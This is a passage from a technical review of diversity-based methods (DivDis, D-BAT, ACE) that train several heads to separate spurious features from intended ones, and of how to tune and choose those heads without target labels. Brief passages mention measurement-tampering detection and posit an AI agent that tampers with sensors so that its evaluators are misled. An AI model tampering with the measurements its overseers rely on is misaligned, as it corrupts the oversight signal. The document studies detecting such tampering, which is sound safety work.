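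A user can't reliably make this choice from the source data. The two rates of disagreement differ by as much as the class proportions of the two concepts differ on the target. In Waterbirds, 78% of the validation images show a landbird but only 50% show land, so the rates of disagreement, 39% and 11%, also differ by 28 points. Under complete correlation, the two concepts have identical proportions in the source data, so the difference there is always zero.

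Daniels and colleagues also used labeled test data to match heads to concepts, but this doesn't affect the choice of diversity weight.

D-BAT's results in the comparison with other methods reflect its tuning as well as the method itself, and it might have done better with another label-free rule. Daniels and colleagues chose its weight by total validation loss, but acknowledged that they had no principled reason to score it with a weight of 1. They also tuned all the methods at each dataset's default mix rate, typically close to 0.5, and reused those settings at other mix rates because early experiments had shown little variation.

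In a test with two small language models, Daniels and colleagues tuned ACE without target labels to detect measurement tampering. ACE beat DivDis but not the best specialized method.

### Label-free validators and their shortfall from the oracle

Domain adaptation has the same selection problem, and researchers there call a score that estimates target accuracy without target labels a *validator*. The main kinds are:

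- *Source accuracy*, as in training-domain validation.
- *Importance weighting*, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target data. Deep embedded validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, does this with a classifier that tells the two domains apart.
- *Entropy*, which favors models that are confident on target inputs. *InfoMax* and *BNM* (batch nuclear-norm maximization) also favor models that spread their answers over the classes.
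- *Clustering scores*, such as soft neighborhood density (SND), which is high when target inputs have many close neighbors in the model's features, and ClassAMI, which compares the model's answers with clusters of those features.
- *Circular validation*, also called reverse validation. It labels the target inputs with the model's own answers, trains a second model on them, and tests that model on the source labels.
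- *Agreement*, which favors the model whose answers are closest to those of a group of models.

The studies in the next table compared validators with oracle selection on the same sets of models. The first two are Musgrave, Belongie and Lim's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) and their 2022 benchmark of a million checkpoints. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Cygert, Sójka and colleagues studied methods that keep updating a model as unlabeled test inputs arrive. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), Xiong, Gallée and colleagues chose among algorithms for brain scans and chest X-rays.

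| Study | Validator | Points below the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues, 2021 | InfoMax | 1.2 to 10.5, by algorithm |
| | DEV | 3.0 to 16.0, by algorithm |
| | SND | 11.5 to 57.8, by algorithm |
| Musgrave and colleagues, 2022 | Best validator for each algorithm | 1.7 to 6.3, by algorithm |
| Cygert and colleagues | Source accuracy, with the method EATA | 0.2 to 7.1, by dataset |
| Xiong and colleagues | DEV with normalized weights | 9.3 on average |
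| | Agreement between algorithms | 6.4 on average |

The 2021 figures leave out models whose source accuracy fell below 98% of the unadapted model's. Without this filter, DEV and SND often chose models that did no better than guessing. On one task in Office31, a set of photographs of office objects, the filter raised the accuracy of the model chosen by DEV from 3.2% to 73.3%, compared with 95.6% for the oracle. Source accuracy can therefore help exclude broken models, even when it can't rank the others.

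Some of the shortfalls in the table are too small. For the 2022 figures, Musgrave and colleagues chose the best validator for each algorithm by comparing validator scores with target accuracy. A user with a new algorithm would have to guess which validator to use. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) also used target accuracy to pick the best validator for each method, and some methods still lost up to 10% accuracy compared with oracle tuning. In their tests on images, text, tables and brain signals, the correlation with target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, and 0.06 or less for DEV, SND and entropy. Even with the first two, a score close to 1 could correspond to an accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

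A shortfall of several points can cancel the whole gain from adaptation. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, a 2026 study of this problem in medical imaging, reports oracle accuracy of 93.2% on one transfer between brain-scan datasets, against 88.2% without adaptation. Xiong and colleagues report the same oracle accuracy on that transfer, but only 87.8% with their agreement rule and 85.7% with the best single validator they report. If the two experiments are as similar as they appear, a hospital without target labels would have done slightly better by not adapting the model.

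Simple baselines do well on some tasks, but a rule that works on one dataset is not a safe default for another. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compared several rules on a transfer from photographs to sketches, where source accuracy had a shortfall of 0.5 and DEV had a shortfall of 4.6. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the shortfall was 9.8 for source accuracy and 0.9 for agreement with the ensemble.

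Musgrave and colleagues' 2021 survey also gives a reason to check the code behind any label-free claim. Of 35 papers with official code, six claimed to use circular validation or a form of importance weighting, but the code for five of them used the oracle and the code for the sixth used entropy. The audit of DivDis, D-BAT and their successors found no such undisclosed use of the oracle.

### Choosing a model by its own training loss

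ACE selects models with the same kind of loss it minimizes in training. Cygert and colleagues found that this generally works badly in test-time adaptation. One method they tested, TENT, makes a model more confident on the test images, but a model can become very confident by putting every image in the same class. When they also used confidence to choose TENT's settings, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 5.3%, compared with 53.6% with no adaptation and 60.2% with the oracle.

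They got better results with a score that differed from the training objective, such as how consistent the model's answers were when they altered the image. But this also failed when they made the task harder. SND had matched the oracle for one method, but when the stream of test images was ten times as long, the model selected with SND had 7.4% accuracy. Using labels for 100 random test images was more reliable, and usually gave settings within one point of the oracle.

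The warning applies less strongly to ACE. The total validation loss includes the source labels, so a model that put every image in one class would score badly. ACE also has a proof that the true pair minimizes its disagreement loss under a stated condition, while confidence alone has no such guarantee. The remaining risk is that the two heads fit the source labels but disagree for the wrong reason. A sensible check would be to choose the weight by total validation loss and then compute a second score that was not used in training.

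### Whether validators survive complete spurious correlation

Most of these validators give a bird classifier and a background classifier the same score on Waterbirds-CC. Both classifiers are right on every source image, so their source accuracy is equal. Importance weighting also scores them equally, because reweighting the source images leaves both with zero error. The method assumes that the source data cover the same kinds of input as the target data, but the Waterbirds-CC source data have no waterbirds on land. Circular validation doesn't separate the two classifiers either, because a second model that learned either concept from the target images would get the source labels right.

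InfoMax and BNM are worse than tied, because they rank the background classifier above the bird classifier. InfoMax is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If both classifiers are certain of every answer, the second term is zero and the score is just the first. That score is 0.69 for the background classifier, which divides the validation images almost evenly, and 0.53 for the bird classifier, which puts 78% of them in one class. BNM gives the same ranking for the same reason. The ranking could reverse with different class proportions, so neither score indicates which concept is intended.

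Clustering scores depend on what the network separates easily. A network that represents mainly the background may form tight clusters of land and water, which would score well. In DivDis, both heads use the same features, so a score computed from those features alone can't distinguish the heads. Agreement between models is the least suitable score. If most of the models in the group use the background, the rule selects a background classifier and rejects the bird classifier because it disagrees with the majority.

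These ties matter less for setting the diversity weight than for choosing a head, because the weight only has to produce both concepts, regardless of which is intended. The bigger problem is that a validator scores one model at a time. If head 2 is an exact copy of head 1, both can get excellent scores even though the weight was too small. A label-free rule for the weight has to score the two heads together, as the total validation loss does.

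Source accuracy also has the opposite bias. In the 2022 benchmark, it was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms on average over Office31, Office-Home and DomainNet126. Yet on DomainNet126, which includes clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches, it selected the model from before adaptation began for all six. DANN, for example, stayed at 36.4% on the transfer from clip art to paintings, while the oracle selected models with 44.6%. One of the six, MCD, trains two classifiers to differ on target inputs and the shared network to reduce that difference, so it is fairly similar to DivDis. For a disagreement-based method, the equivalent mistake would be selecting a diversity weight of zero.

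More unlabeled data or a better validator won't always help. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that reliable selection is impossible when the selector has the same evidence in two situations with different best choices. In experiments on CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, they reversed the best choice without changing the overall statistics of the test data. Additional evidence helped only if it distinguished the two situations. For the diversity weight, the missing evidence is often the mix rate. A head that differs from the background on half the target images could be right at a mix rate of 0.5 and badly wrong at 0.2. A user who knows the approximate mix rate can rule out one of these cases, and ACE can use that knowledge directly.

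Circular validation may still help set an upper limit on the weight. Suppose head 2 has learned to recognize target photographs and reverses the background rule on them. Its source accuracy is perfect, so the limit from source data never applies. But a second model trained on its target answers would learn to call animals on grass "camel", and so get the source photographs wrong. This would expose the reversed head without any target labels, provided the second model didn't also learn to tell the two sets of photographs apart. Circular validation requires training another model for every weight, and Lalou and colleagues left it out of their tests of deep networks for that reason. Comparing only a handful of weights would take a modest amount of extra training, and Waterbirds-CC would be a good first test.

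## Choosing the number of heads

The searches for a diversity weight described so far all used a fixed number of heads, usually two. Two is the right number when exactly two features predict the source labels, as bird and background do in Waterbirds-CC. But suppose that every cow in the training photographs also wears an ear tag and was photographed in the morning. The animal, the background, the tag and the light each predict every label. Two heads could learn the background and the light, and there would be no animal head to choose.

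The user seldom knows how many such features there are, and with D-BAT their order matters too. Pagliardini and colleagues describe their aim as finding the best of the k simplest classifiers, so the user needs at least as many heads as the intended feature's rank in simplicity. That rank is no easier to know than the number of features.

### Two and four heads on the collages

The best evidence that the number of heads matters comes from collages designed by Teney and colleagues. Each collage combines a handwritten digit, a photographed house number (from the SVHN dataset), a piece of clothing and a CIFAR photograph, and all four predict the label in the source data. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on the collages with two heads and with four. In their unlabeled collages, the four pictures varied independently, which suits mutual information. The table gives the accuracy of the best head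 for each feature, in percent.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Teney and colleagues, 8 classifiers | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Teney and colleagues, 16 classifiers | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Four heads did better than two on every feature, and Lee and colleagues conclude that using the correct number is "crucial". They knew the correct number because the dataset has four parts. They tried only two and four, so the experiment doesn't show that four is better than three, five or eight.

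The table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs, and the variation may be large. When Lee and colleagues reran the older method with eight classifiers, its accuracy on house numbers was 70.0% instead of the published 82.1%. The gain from four heads is smaller than that difference. However, the gain seems to be real, because it appeared again when they doubled the resolution of the collages. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.0% on house numbers and from 61.8% to 69.2% on clothing.

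The right number isn't enough by itself, since the best CIFAR accuracy with four heads was still far below the upper bound of 68.7%.

### What a surplus head learns

The four target photographs from the earlier examples suggest that a surplus head would not copy one of the others. Suppose that head 1 classifies by background and head 2 by animal, both with certainty, and that no third feature exists. Head 3 has to fit the source labels, so if it treats source and target photographs alike, it must label the cow on grass a cow and the camel on sand a camel. Only its labels for the two disputed photographs, the cow on sand and the camel on grass, can vary.

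| Head 3 | Probability of "cow" for the cow on sand | Probability of "cow" for the camel on grass | Mutual information with heads 1 and 2, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the animal head | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "Cow" if either the animal or the background suggests it | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The undecided head has the lowest possible total, and it also scores better than a confident head under D-BAT. On a disputed photograph the first two heads give opposite answers, so any definite answer from head 3 agrees with one of them. If the first two heads give their preferred class a probability of 0.9, the average agreement on these photographs is 0.96 when head 3 is equally confident and 0.69 when it is undecided. A surplus head is therefore likely to be undecided on the photographs where the concepts differ.

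With more features, a surplus head can be confident and still useless. In the collages, four heads that each follow one picture are independent of one another, so their mutual information is zero. But a head could also follow three pictures at once, predicting the first class when an odd number of them belong to it. This odd rule is always right on source data, where all three pictures belong to the same class, and on the unlabeled collages it is independent of each individual picture. There are four such rules, one for each set of three pictures, so eight heads can satisfy the DivDis objective perfectly even though only four of them correspond to a real feature. A network would probably find the odd rules hard to learn, but the objective doesn't rule them out, even when the number of heads is correct.

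### Results from two heads to 64

Benoit and colleagues tested whether more heads could make up for a weaker network. For each method and dataset, they took the second-best network from their architecture comparison and trained it with two to five heads. An oracle picked the best head each time. The figures are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home, in percent.

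| Dataset and method | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

The largest gain from extra heads was 2.3 points, for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, where the standard deviation between runs was 6 points or more with two, three or four heads. The best network was 10 to 20 points ahead, so extra heads barely narrowed the gap. On the pairs of digits and vehicles, more heads also did not compensate for an unsuitable mix rate.

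The D-BAT rows can't fall, because adding a D-BAT head leaves the earlier ones unchanged and the oracle can still select them. The accuracy of each new head is more informative. On Waterbirds-CC, the second head reached 57.1% in the worst group, and the third, fourth and fifth reached 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. A head that was undecided on the disputed photographs would score about the same, or slightly below 50%, but these figures alone don't prove that indecision is the cause. On Office-Home, which has no planted spurious feature, the later heads scored between 60.8% and 62.6%, much like the second.

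DivDis heads share a network and train together, so adding one can harm the rest. This may explain the steady decline on Office-Home. Benoit and colleagues also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, using the usual pretrained ResNet-50, and even the best head became less accurate as heads were added. They suspect that the disagreement term is poorly optimized beyond about eight heads because it averages over all pairs of heads, and they suggest penalizing the worst pair instead.

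With H heads, each head belongs to H − 1 pairs, and the total number of pairs grows from one with two heads to six with four and 2,016 with 64. The DivDis code divides the penalty by H², so the total weight on each head's pairs falls from 1/4 with two heads to 3/16 with four and 63/4,096 with 64, about a sixteenth of its value with two. Anyone who changes the number of heads should therefore tune λ1 again, because a comparison that keeps λ1 fixed partly measures the effect of a weaker penalty.

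The methods also differ in how much computation additional heads require. On the collages, going from two DivDis heads to four added 68 parameters to a network of 3,428. Benoit and colleagues considered training 64 networks for D-BAT too computationally demanding.

These experiments all needed one good head. Choosing how many heads to average is a different question. Pagliardini and colleagues found that averaged D-BAT ensembles of up to five networks did better than ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds and Office-Home.

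### Why many diverse heads can all be wrong

In their toy task with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads, which together covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the source data. Twenty were enough because a line through the middle can vary only in its angle, and 20 lines cover a quarter turn well. A neural network has far more freedom, so training many heads doesn't guarantee that one of them is good. If the network can give any answer to each of n target inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers for two classes, all compatible with the source labels.

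Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of diverse heads may not include an accurate one. They call heads diverse if every pair agrees on at most half of the target inputs. With n target inputs and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 diverse heads, none of which is right on more than half of the inputs.

The case of four photographs shows how. Let the correct answers be cow, cow, camel, camel. Now take these seven heads:

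- cow, camel, cow, camel
- camel, cow, camel, cow
- cow, camel, camel, cow
- camel, cow, cow, camel
- cow, cow, cow, cow
- camel, camel, camel, camel
- camel, camel, cow, cow

Any two of these heads agree on two photographs or on none. The first six get two answers right and the last gets none. For larger n, the proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of 2n strings of n binary digits in which every two strings differ in at least half their positions. Flipping the digits at the same positions in every string doesn't change where the strings differ, so one can turn any chosen string into the correct answers. The remaining 2n − 1 strings are the bad heads.

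The proposition is slightly too general, because such a code exists whenever n is a power of two but not for every n. For n = 3 the claim is false, since there can be at most three such heads instead of five. This correction makes little difference to users, because 1,024 target images already allow 2,047 useless heads.

The proof shows only that such heads can exist, and training may never find them. Benoit and colleagues checked this with an agreement score. They trained two networks from different starting points on a head's answers and measured how often the networks agreed on new images. A high score means the answers follow a pattern the network learns easily. On CIFAR-10, divided into two groups of classes, the true labels scored 0.83 and random target labels 0.63. The D-BAT and DivDis heads scored 0.82 and 0.81, nearly as high as the true labels, but their accuracy was only 60.1%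 and 57.3%.

The heads had learned real patterns, but not the intended one. On Waterbirds, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised the best DivDis head's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3%. No change in the number of heads improved accuracy nearly as much.

### The bias from reporting the best head

Training more heads can raise the measured accuracy of the best one even when none is truly more accurate. Suppose someone trains 20 heads, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests them on the same 200 labeled target images. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.5 · 0.5 / 200), or 3.54 percentage points. If the heads' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best head's measured accuracy will therefore average 56.6%, which is 6.6 points above its true accuracy.

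The size of the bias depends on the number of heads and the number of labels:

| Heads, all with a true accuracy of 50% | Bias with 200 labels, in points | Bias with 1,199 labels, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 8.3 | 3.4 |

A user who compared 2 heads with 20 on the same 200 labels would therefore see an average gain of 4.6 points even though the extra heads add nothing. The bias nearly disappears when one head is far better than the rest, because that head is chosen regardless of the noise. The bias is worst when all the heads are poor, which is also when a user most needs an accurate estimate.

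Picking the best head on labeled target data overstates its accuracy slightly more when the heads disagree. Near-copies make the same mistakes, so the best of 20 near-copies gains little from luck. If two heads always give opposite answers, one scores above its true accuracy whenever the other scores below, and with 200 labels the bias is 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for two heads whose errors are independent. Comparing the best disagreeing head with the best member of an ordinary ensemble therefore slightly favors the disagreeing heads, even if both methods use the same number of heads.

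Choosing the head with some of the labels and measuring its accuracy with the others removes the bias, but splitting 200 labels in half raises the standard error to 5 points. The bias also makes the results of Benoit and colleagues more convincing, because it favored larger sets of heads under their oracle and those sets still didn't perform best.

### Disagreement groups in ACE

In ACE, extra heads create a further problem because they multiply the kinds of disagreement, which Daniels and colleagues define by the full list of answers. With F heads and two classes there are 2^F lists, two of which are unanimous, so there are 2^F − 2 kinds of disagreement: 2 for two heads and 14 for four. By default, ACE splits its bound on the mix rate evenly between the kinds, which, after rounding down, gives these numbers for a batch of 64 target images:

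| Heads | Kinds of disagreement | Images selected per kind, bound of 0.1 | Images selected per kind, bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 62 | 0 | 0 |

With four heads and a bound of 0.1, ACE would select no images from a batch smaller than 140, because the number for each kind of disagreement would round down to zero. The loss would then not train the heads to differ. The version of the loss with a combined bound avoids this rounding, but a few common kinds of disagreement could then account for all the selected images.

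Some kinds may also never occur in the target data, and requiring them breaks the condition under which the true concepts have the lowest loss. Prior knowledge can rule out some of them. In the measurement tampering tests, the agent never tampered when the outcome was really good, so Daniels and colleagues used only one of the two kinds. All their experiments use two heads, so how ACE performs with more is unknown.

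### Setting the number without target labels

The most direct approach is to use *domain knowledge*. A radiologist who suspects that a classifier could use either the chest drain or the scanner's markings would train three heads, one for each of those features and one for the disease. The collage results support this approach, since four heads did better than two when the experimenters knew there were four features. But that is an ideal case, and a user who has overlooked a feature will choose too few heads.

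Another approach is to *add heads until a new one duplicates an old one*. D-BAT's sequential training seems suited to this, although its algorithm takes the number of heads as an input. The example with the third head suggests that waiting for a duplicate is a mistake, because a surplus head tends to become undecided instead. It might be better to stop when a new head is confident on source images but unsure wherever the earlier heads differ, which a user can check without labels. The D-BAT results on Waterbirds-CC fit this idea, but Benoit and colleagues measured accuracy there, not confidence, and their Office-Home accuracies show no clear stopping point. This test would also miss heads that learn the odd rules in the collages, because those heads are confident and duplicate nothing.

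*A fixed small number* of heads, in practice two, has the most evidence behind it. Most of the published successes used two heads, and going up to five brought no useful gain on Waterbirds-CC or Office-Home. However, this evidence is partly circular because Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the paired images were designed to have two known features. Results on them can't show what a user loses by training two heads on a problem with three features.

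Two heads is still a sensible default, with one more for each further feature the user has a specific reason to suspect. The user should settle the number before looking at any target labels. Trying two to five heads and keeping the number with the best target accuracy is oracle selection. It adds the bias of picking the best of four runs to the bias of picking the best head within each run.

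## Choosing the final head

Suppose training on Waterbirds-CC has worked, so that one head classifies by bird and the other by background. A user who wants to classify birds still has to find out which head does that. Labeled source data and unlabeled target data helped somewhat with choosing the diversity weight, but no amount of either is enough to identify the right head.

### Why unlabeled target data is not enough

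Suppose two binary concepts agree on every source input but differ on a fraction r of the target inputs, where r is the mix rate. Consider any rule that produces a classifier using only source labels and unlabeled target inputs.

1. The data are the same whichever concept the user intends, so the rule returns the same classifier in both cases.
2. On every target input where the concepts differ, that classifier's answer matches one concept and contradicts the other.
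3. Its error rates in the two cases therefore add up to at least r, so one of them is at least r/2.

If the rule involves chance, the same holds for its average error.

On the Waterbirds validation images, r is 0.50, so any such rule has an error of at least 25% for one of the two intentions. Picking one of two perfect heads is riskier, because the error is zero if the pick is right and 50% if it is wrong. A classifier could keep the error at 25% in both cases only by predicting from the bird on half the disputed images and from the background on the other half, which would make it useless for either intention.

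The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it covers every label-free validator. A larger network or more heads would not help, and the problem gets worse with more candidate concepts. In the unlabeled collages, four pictures vary independently, and any of them could be the intended one. A majority vote among the four gives the lowest possible error averaged over those four cases, which is 5/16, or 31%.

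### Impossibility results in domain adaptation

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general result. They consider a learner with labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and ask which of three common assumptions guarantee a low target error:

- *Covariate shift*: any given input has the same label probabilities in the source and the target.
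- *Similar inputs*: source and target inputs have similar distributions. The distance between them is twice the largest gap in probability on any set of inputs where two of the available classifiers differ.
- *A good joint classifier*: one of the available classifiers has a low error on both source and target.

Earlier work had shown that similar source and target inputs and a good joint classifier are together enough for adaptation. Assuming covariate shift in place of either condition is not enough. For any learner and any amount of data, some labeling of the target then gives the learner at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more. The proof uses two opposite labelings of the target. Both fit the source data, so the learner can't tell them apart, and its errors on the two add up to 1. This is the argument above with r = 1.

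In Waterbirds-CC, the label depends only on the bird in both source and target, and a bird classifier does well on both, so two of the assumptions hold. The assumption that source and target inputs are similar does not. Images whose bird and background don't match have probability zero in the source and 0.50 in the target, so the distance between the two input distributions is at least 1, out of a maximum of 2. For a mix rate of r, the distance is at least 2r, so assuming similar inputs means assuming a small mix rate.

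Many domain adaptation methods try to create this similarity by training the network to represent source and target data alike. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that most baseline methods generalized poorly on three benchmarks with spurious correlations, and that some did worse than ordinary training. It attributes this to matching the overall distribution of inputs, which can align the backgrounds instead of the birds. Pagliardini and colleagues make a similar point about colored digits, where a classifier that uses only color can work the same way in every domain.

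Ben-David and Urner later showed, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that the amount of data required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Yet *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a single labeled target example would be enough to find the right classifier in one of their settings.

### What gets around the proof

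Ben-David and colleagues leave two options, which are to make further assumptions about how source and target are related or to use some target labels. For choosing a head, the assumption is often a prior preference. If the user thinks the bird is the intended concept with probability q and picks the bird head, the expected error is (1 − q)r, which is 5% when q is 0.9 and r is 0.5. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the error is still 50% if the preference is wrong.

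Benoit and colleagues always chose the second D-BAT head. A user who does the same needs some reason to believe that ordinary training will learn the unintended feature first.

The user usually knows what the classifier is for. Anyone who can tell the intended object from its background can supply the missing information by labeling a few target images, checking what each head responds to, or writing down the task. Lee and colleagues propose two labeling methods and one checking method.

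### Labels for disputed or random inputs

In *active querying*, the DivDis default, the user labels the target inputs on which the heads differ most. If two heads follow the two concepts exactly, one label is enough to choose between them. In *random querying*, the user labels a random sample of target inputs, many of which may be no more useful than source images for distinguishing the heads.

Lee and colleagues compared active and random querying on the paired digits and vehicles, where the vehicle is the intended feature. Active querying needed only one label to find the better head, while random querying needed about 32.

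A rough calculation gives a similar figure for random querying. Suppose the digit head always follows the digit, which makes it right half the time, and the vehicle head is right 75% of the time, close to what DivDis achieved. The heads then disagree on half of the inputs, and the vehicle head is right on 75% of those. If ties are broken by a coin toss, the vehicle head is chosen 63% of the time with one random label and about 98% of the time with 32. With one label for a typical input on which the heads disagree, it would be chosen only 75% of the time. Active querying did better, probably because the vehicle head is confident and usually right on the inputs where the heads differ most.

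Random labels have the practical advantage of not depending on the heads, so the user can collect them before training and reuse them for every diversity weight. However, choosing the best of many heads on one set of labels overstates that head's accuracy. The number of random labels needed depends on the mix rate. If the heads follow the two concepts exactly, getting at least a 95% chance of the right choice takes four labels at a mix rate of 0.5 and 45 at a mix rate of 0.05.

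Disagreement between heads is a better guide to what to label than one model's uncertainty, which many active learning methods use. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be highly confident on examples it gets wrong. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently misclassify a duck in a field, so a user who labels only its uncertain cases may never label that photograph. The two heads give opposite answers on it, as long as the diversity weight was large enough to separate them.

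Active querying also concentrates labels on the cases where labeling mistakes do the most damage. If an AI agent has tampered with the sensors and the labeler relies on them, each label for a disputed case will favor the head that relies on the sensor readings. Collecting more of these labels would only add to the apparent evidence for the wrong head.

### How many random labels are enough

Lee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of labels for random querying. Let N heads have target error rates l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_N, and let Δ = l₂ − l₁ be the gap between the best and second-best heads. The user measures each head's error on the same m randomly chosen labeled examples.

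If every measured error is within Δ/2 of the true one, the best head has the lowest measured error, apart from a possible tie. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent observations strays from its true value. For one head, the probability of being off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 · exp(−mΔ²/2). For N heads, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk of a wrong choice, δ, and solving for m gives

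m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

(The published proof calls a wrong choice a superset of the event that some estimate is off. It is a subset, which is what the argument needs.)

For two heads and 95% confidence, the numerator is 2(ln 4 − ln 0.05), or 8.76, so an accuracy gap of 0.3 requires 98 labels and a gap of 1 requires 9. The table gives the number of labels for other cases at the same confidence level.

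| Heads | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 877 | 98 | 36 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,016 | 113 | 41 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,337 | 149 | 54 | 14 |

The number of labels needed to choose the best head depends far more on the accuracy gap between the two best heads than on the number of heads. This gap can't exceed the share of target inputs on which those two heads differ, so a low mix rate usually means a small gap and a need for many labels.

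These numbers are conservative. A gap of 1 means that one head is always right and the other always wrong, so a single label would be enough. For the digits and vehicles, where the gap was about 0.25, the formula gives 141 labels, but about 32 worked in practice. The formula overestimates partly because the proof treats each head separately, even though the same labels are used to score them all. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between two heads gives 2 · ln(1/δ) / Δ², which is 67 labels for a gap of 0.3 and 6 for a gap of 1.

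The formula assumes that the labeled inputs are a random sample of the target data, so it doesn't cover active querying, the DivDis default. The head that is more accurate on the inputs where the heads disagree most may be less accurate overall. Suppose two heads disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 target images. Head A is right on 1,200 of these and head B on 800, so A's overall accuracy is four percentage points higher. If the 16 images with the largest disagreement are all dark, and B is more accurate on dark images, active querying will choose B.

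A simple remedy is to label a random sample of the disputed images. Images on which the heads agree can't affect the comparison, so they don't need labels. In this example, 150 labels would be enough for 95% confidence, while a random sample of all the images would need about 750 to include that many disputed ones. A random sample of the disputed images is also less likely than the most disputed ones to come entirely from one group. If the most disputed Waterbirds images were all landbirds on water, a head that predicted "landbird" too readily would get a perfect score.

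When one head is much more accurate than the other, none of this matters much, and 16 active labels are plenty to choose between them. The risk is greatest when each head has learned a mix of features and the heads are close in accuracy.

### Inspecting what each head looks at

The third DivDis option needs no target labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to a random source image containing a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle matters can choose a head from that image alone. Six more random source images were just as clear.

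This doesn't contradict the proof, because the choice comes from the person's knowledge of the task. But the digits and vehicles are an ideal case, since the two features occupy separate parts of the image. When features overlap, the highlighted regions could look similar for both heads. For example, a digit's color and shape occupy the same pixels, and a chest drain may lie across the lung that a doctor would examine. Seven images are also only a demonstration. A proper test would measure how often people choose the right head, preferably on images where they don't already know which features to expect.

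Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison by using existing outlines of objects, such as those for ImageNet and COCO. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model to compare explanations of a classifier's predictions with a written specification of each class. The method checks the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn, and uses the results to correct the classifier. A user of DivDis could run the same comparison on each head and keep the one that best fits the specification.

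### Choosing from a written description

A sentence such as "sort the birds by species and ignore the background" contains the information that the data lack. Recent work uses language models to apply this kind of knowledge, mostly to find or correct shortcuts in one classifier. Parts of that work could also help to choose between heads.

In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads unlabeled training texts and proposes surface patterns that recur in them but are not logically necessary for the task. Each pattern comes with an expression that a computer can evaluate on any text. Someone choosing between heads could evaluate these expressions on the target texts and reject a head whose answers closely follow one of the patterns.

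*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) does something similar for images. It uses multimodal models to divide the attributes of a class into core and non-core ones, and a non-core attribute counts as spurious if it has more weight in the prediction than at least one core attribute. If "lake" has more weight than "webbed feet" when a head predicts "waterbird", that head is probably the background classifier.

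The most direct approach would be to have a vision-language model label the disputed images instead of a person. If it were right 80% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority of 15 labels would pick the right head more than 99% of the time. But a model that tends to rely on the background would mislabel most of the disputed images, so it would almost always select the wrong head. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) studies classifiers that match images to phrases such as "a photo of a [class name]", and notes that such a classifier must itself resist every spurious attribute in the data.

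There is evidence that a method can follow a more prominent feature instead of the one described in writing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting true-or-false judgments from a language model without labels for the task. Some used prompts alone, and others used probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. One dataset contained political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the answers matched political leaning better than accuracy for every method except one type of probe ensemble. On comments from a news site, most methods followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

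These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model might follow the description much better. Anyone planning to choose a head this way should first try it on a benchmark where the intended concept is less obvious than the unintended one.

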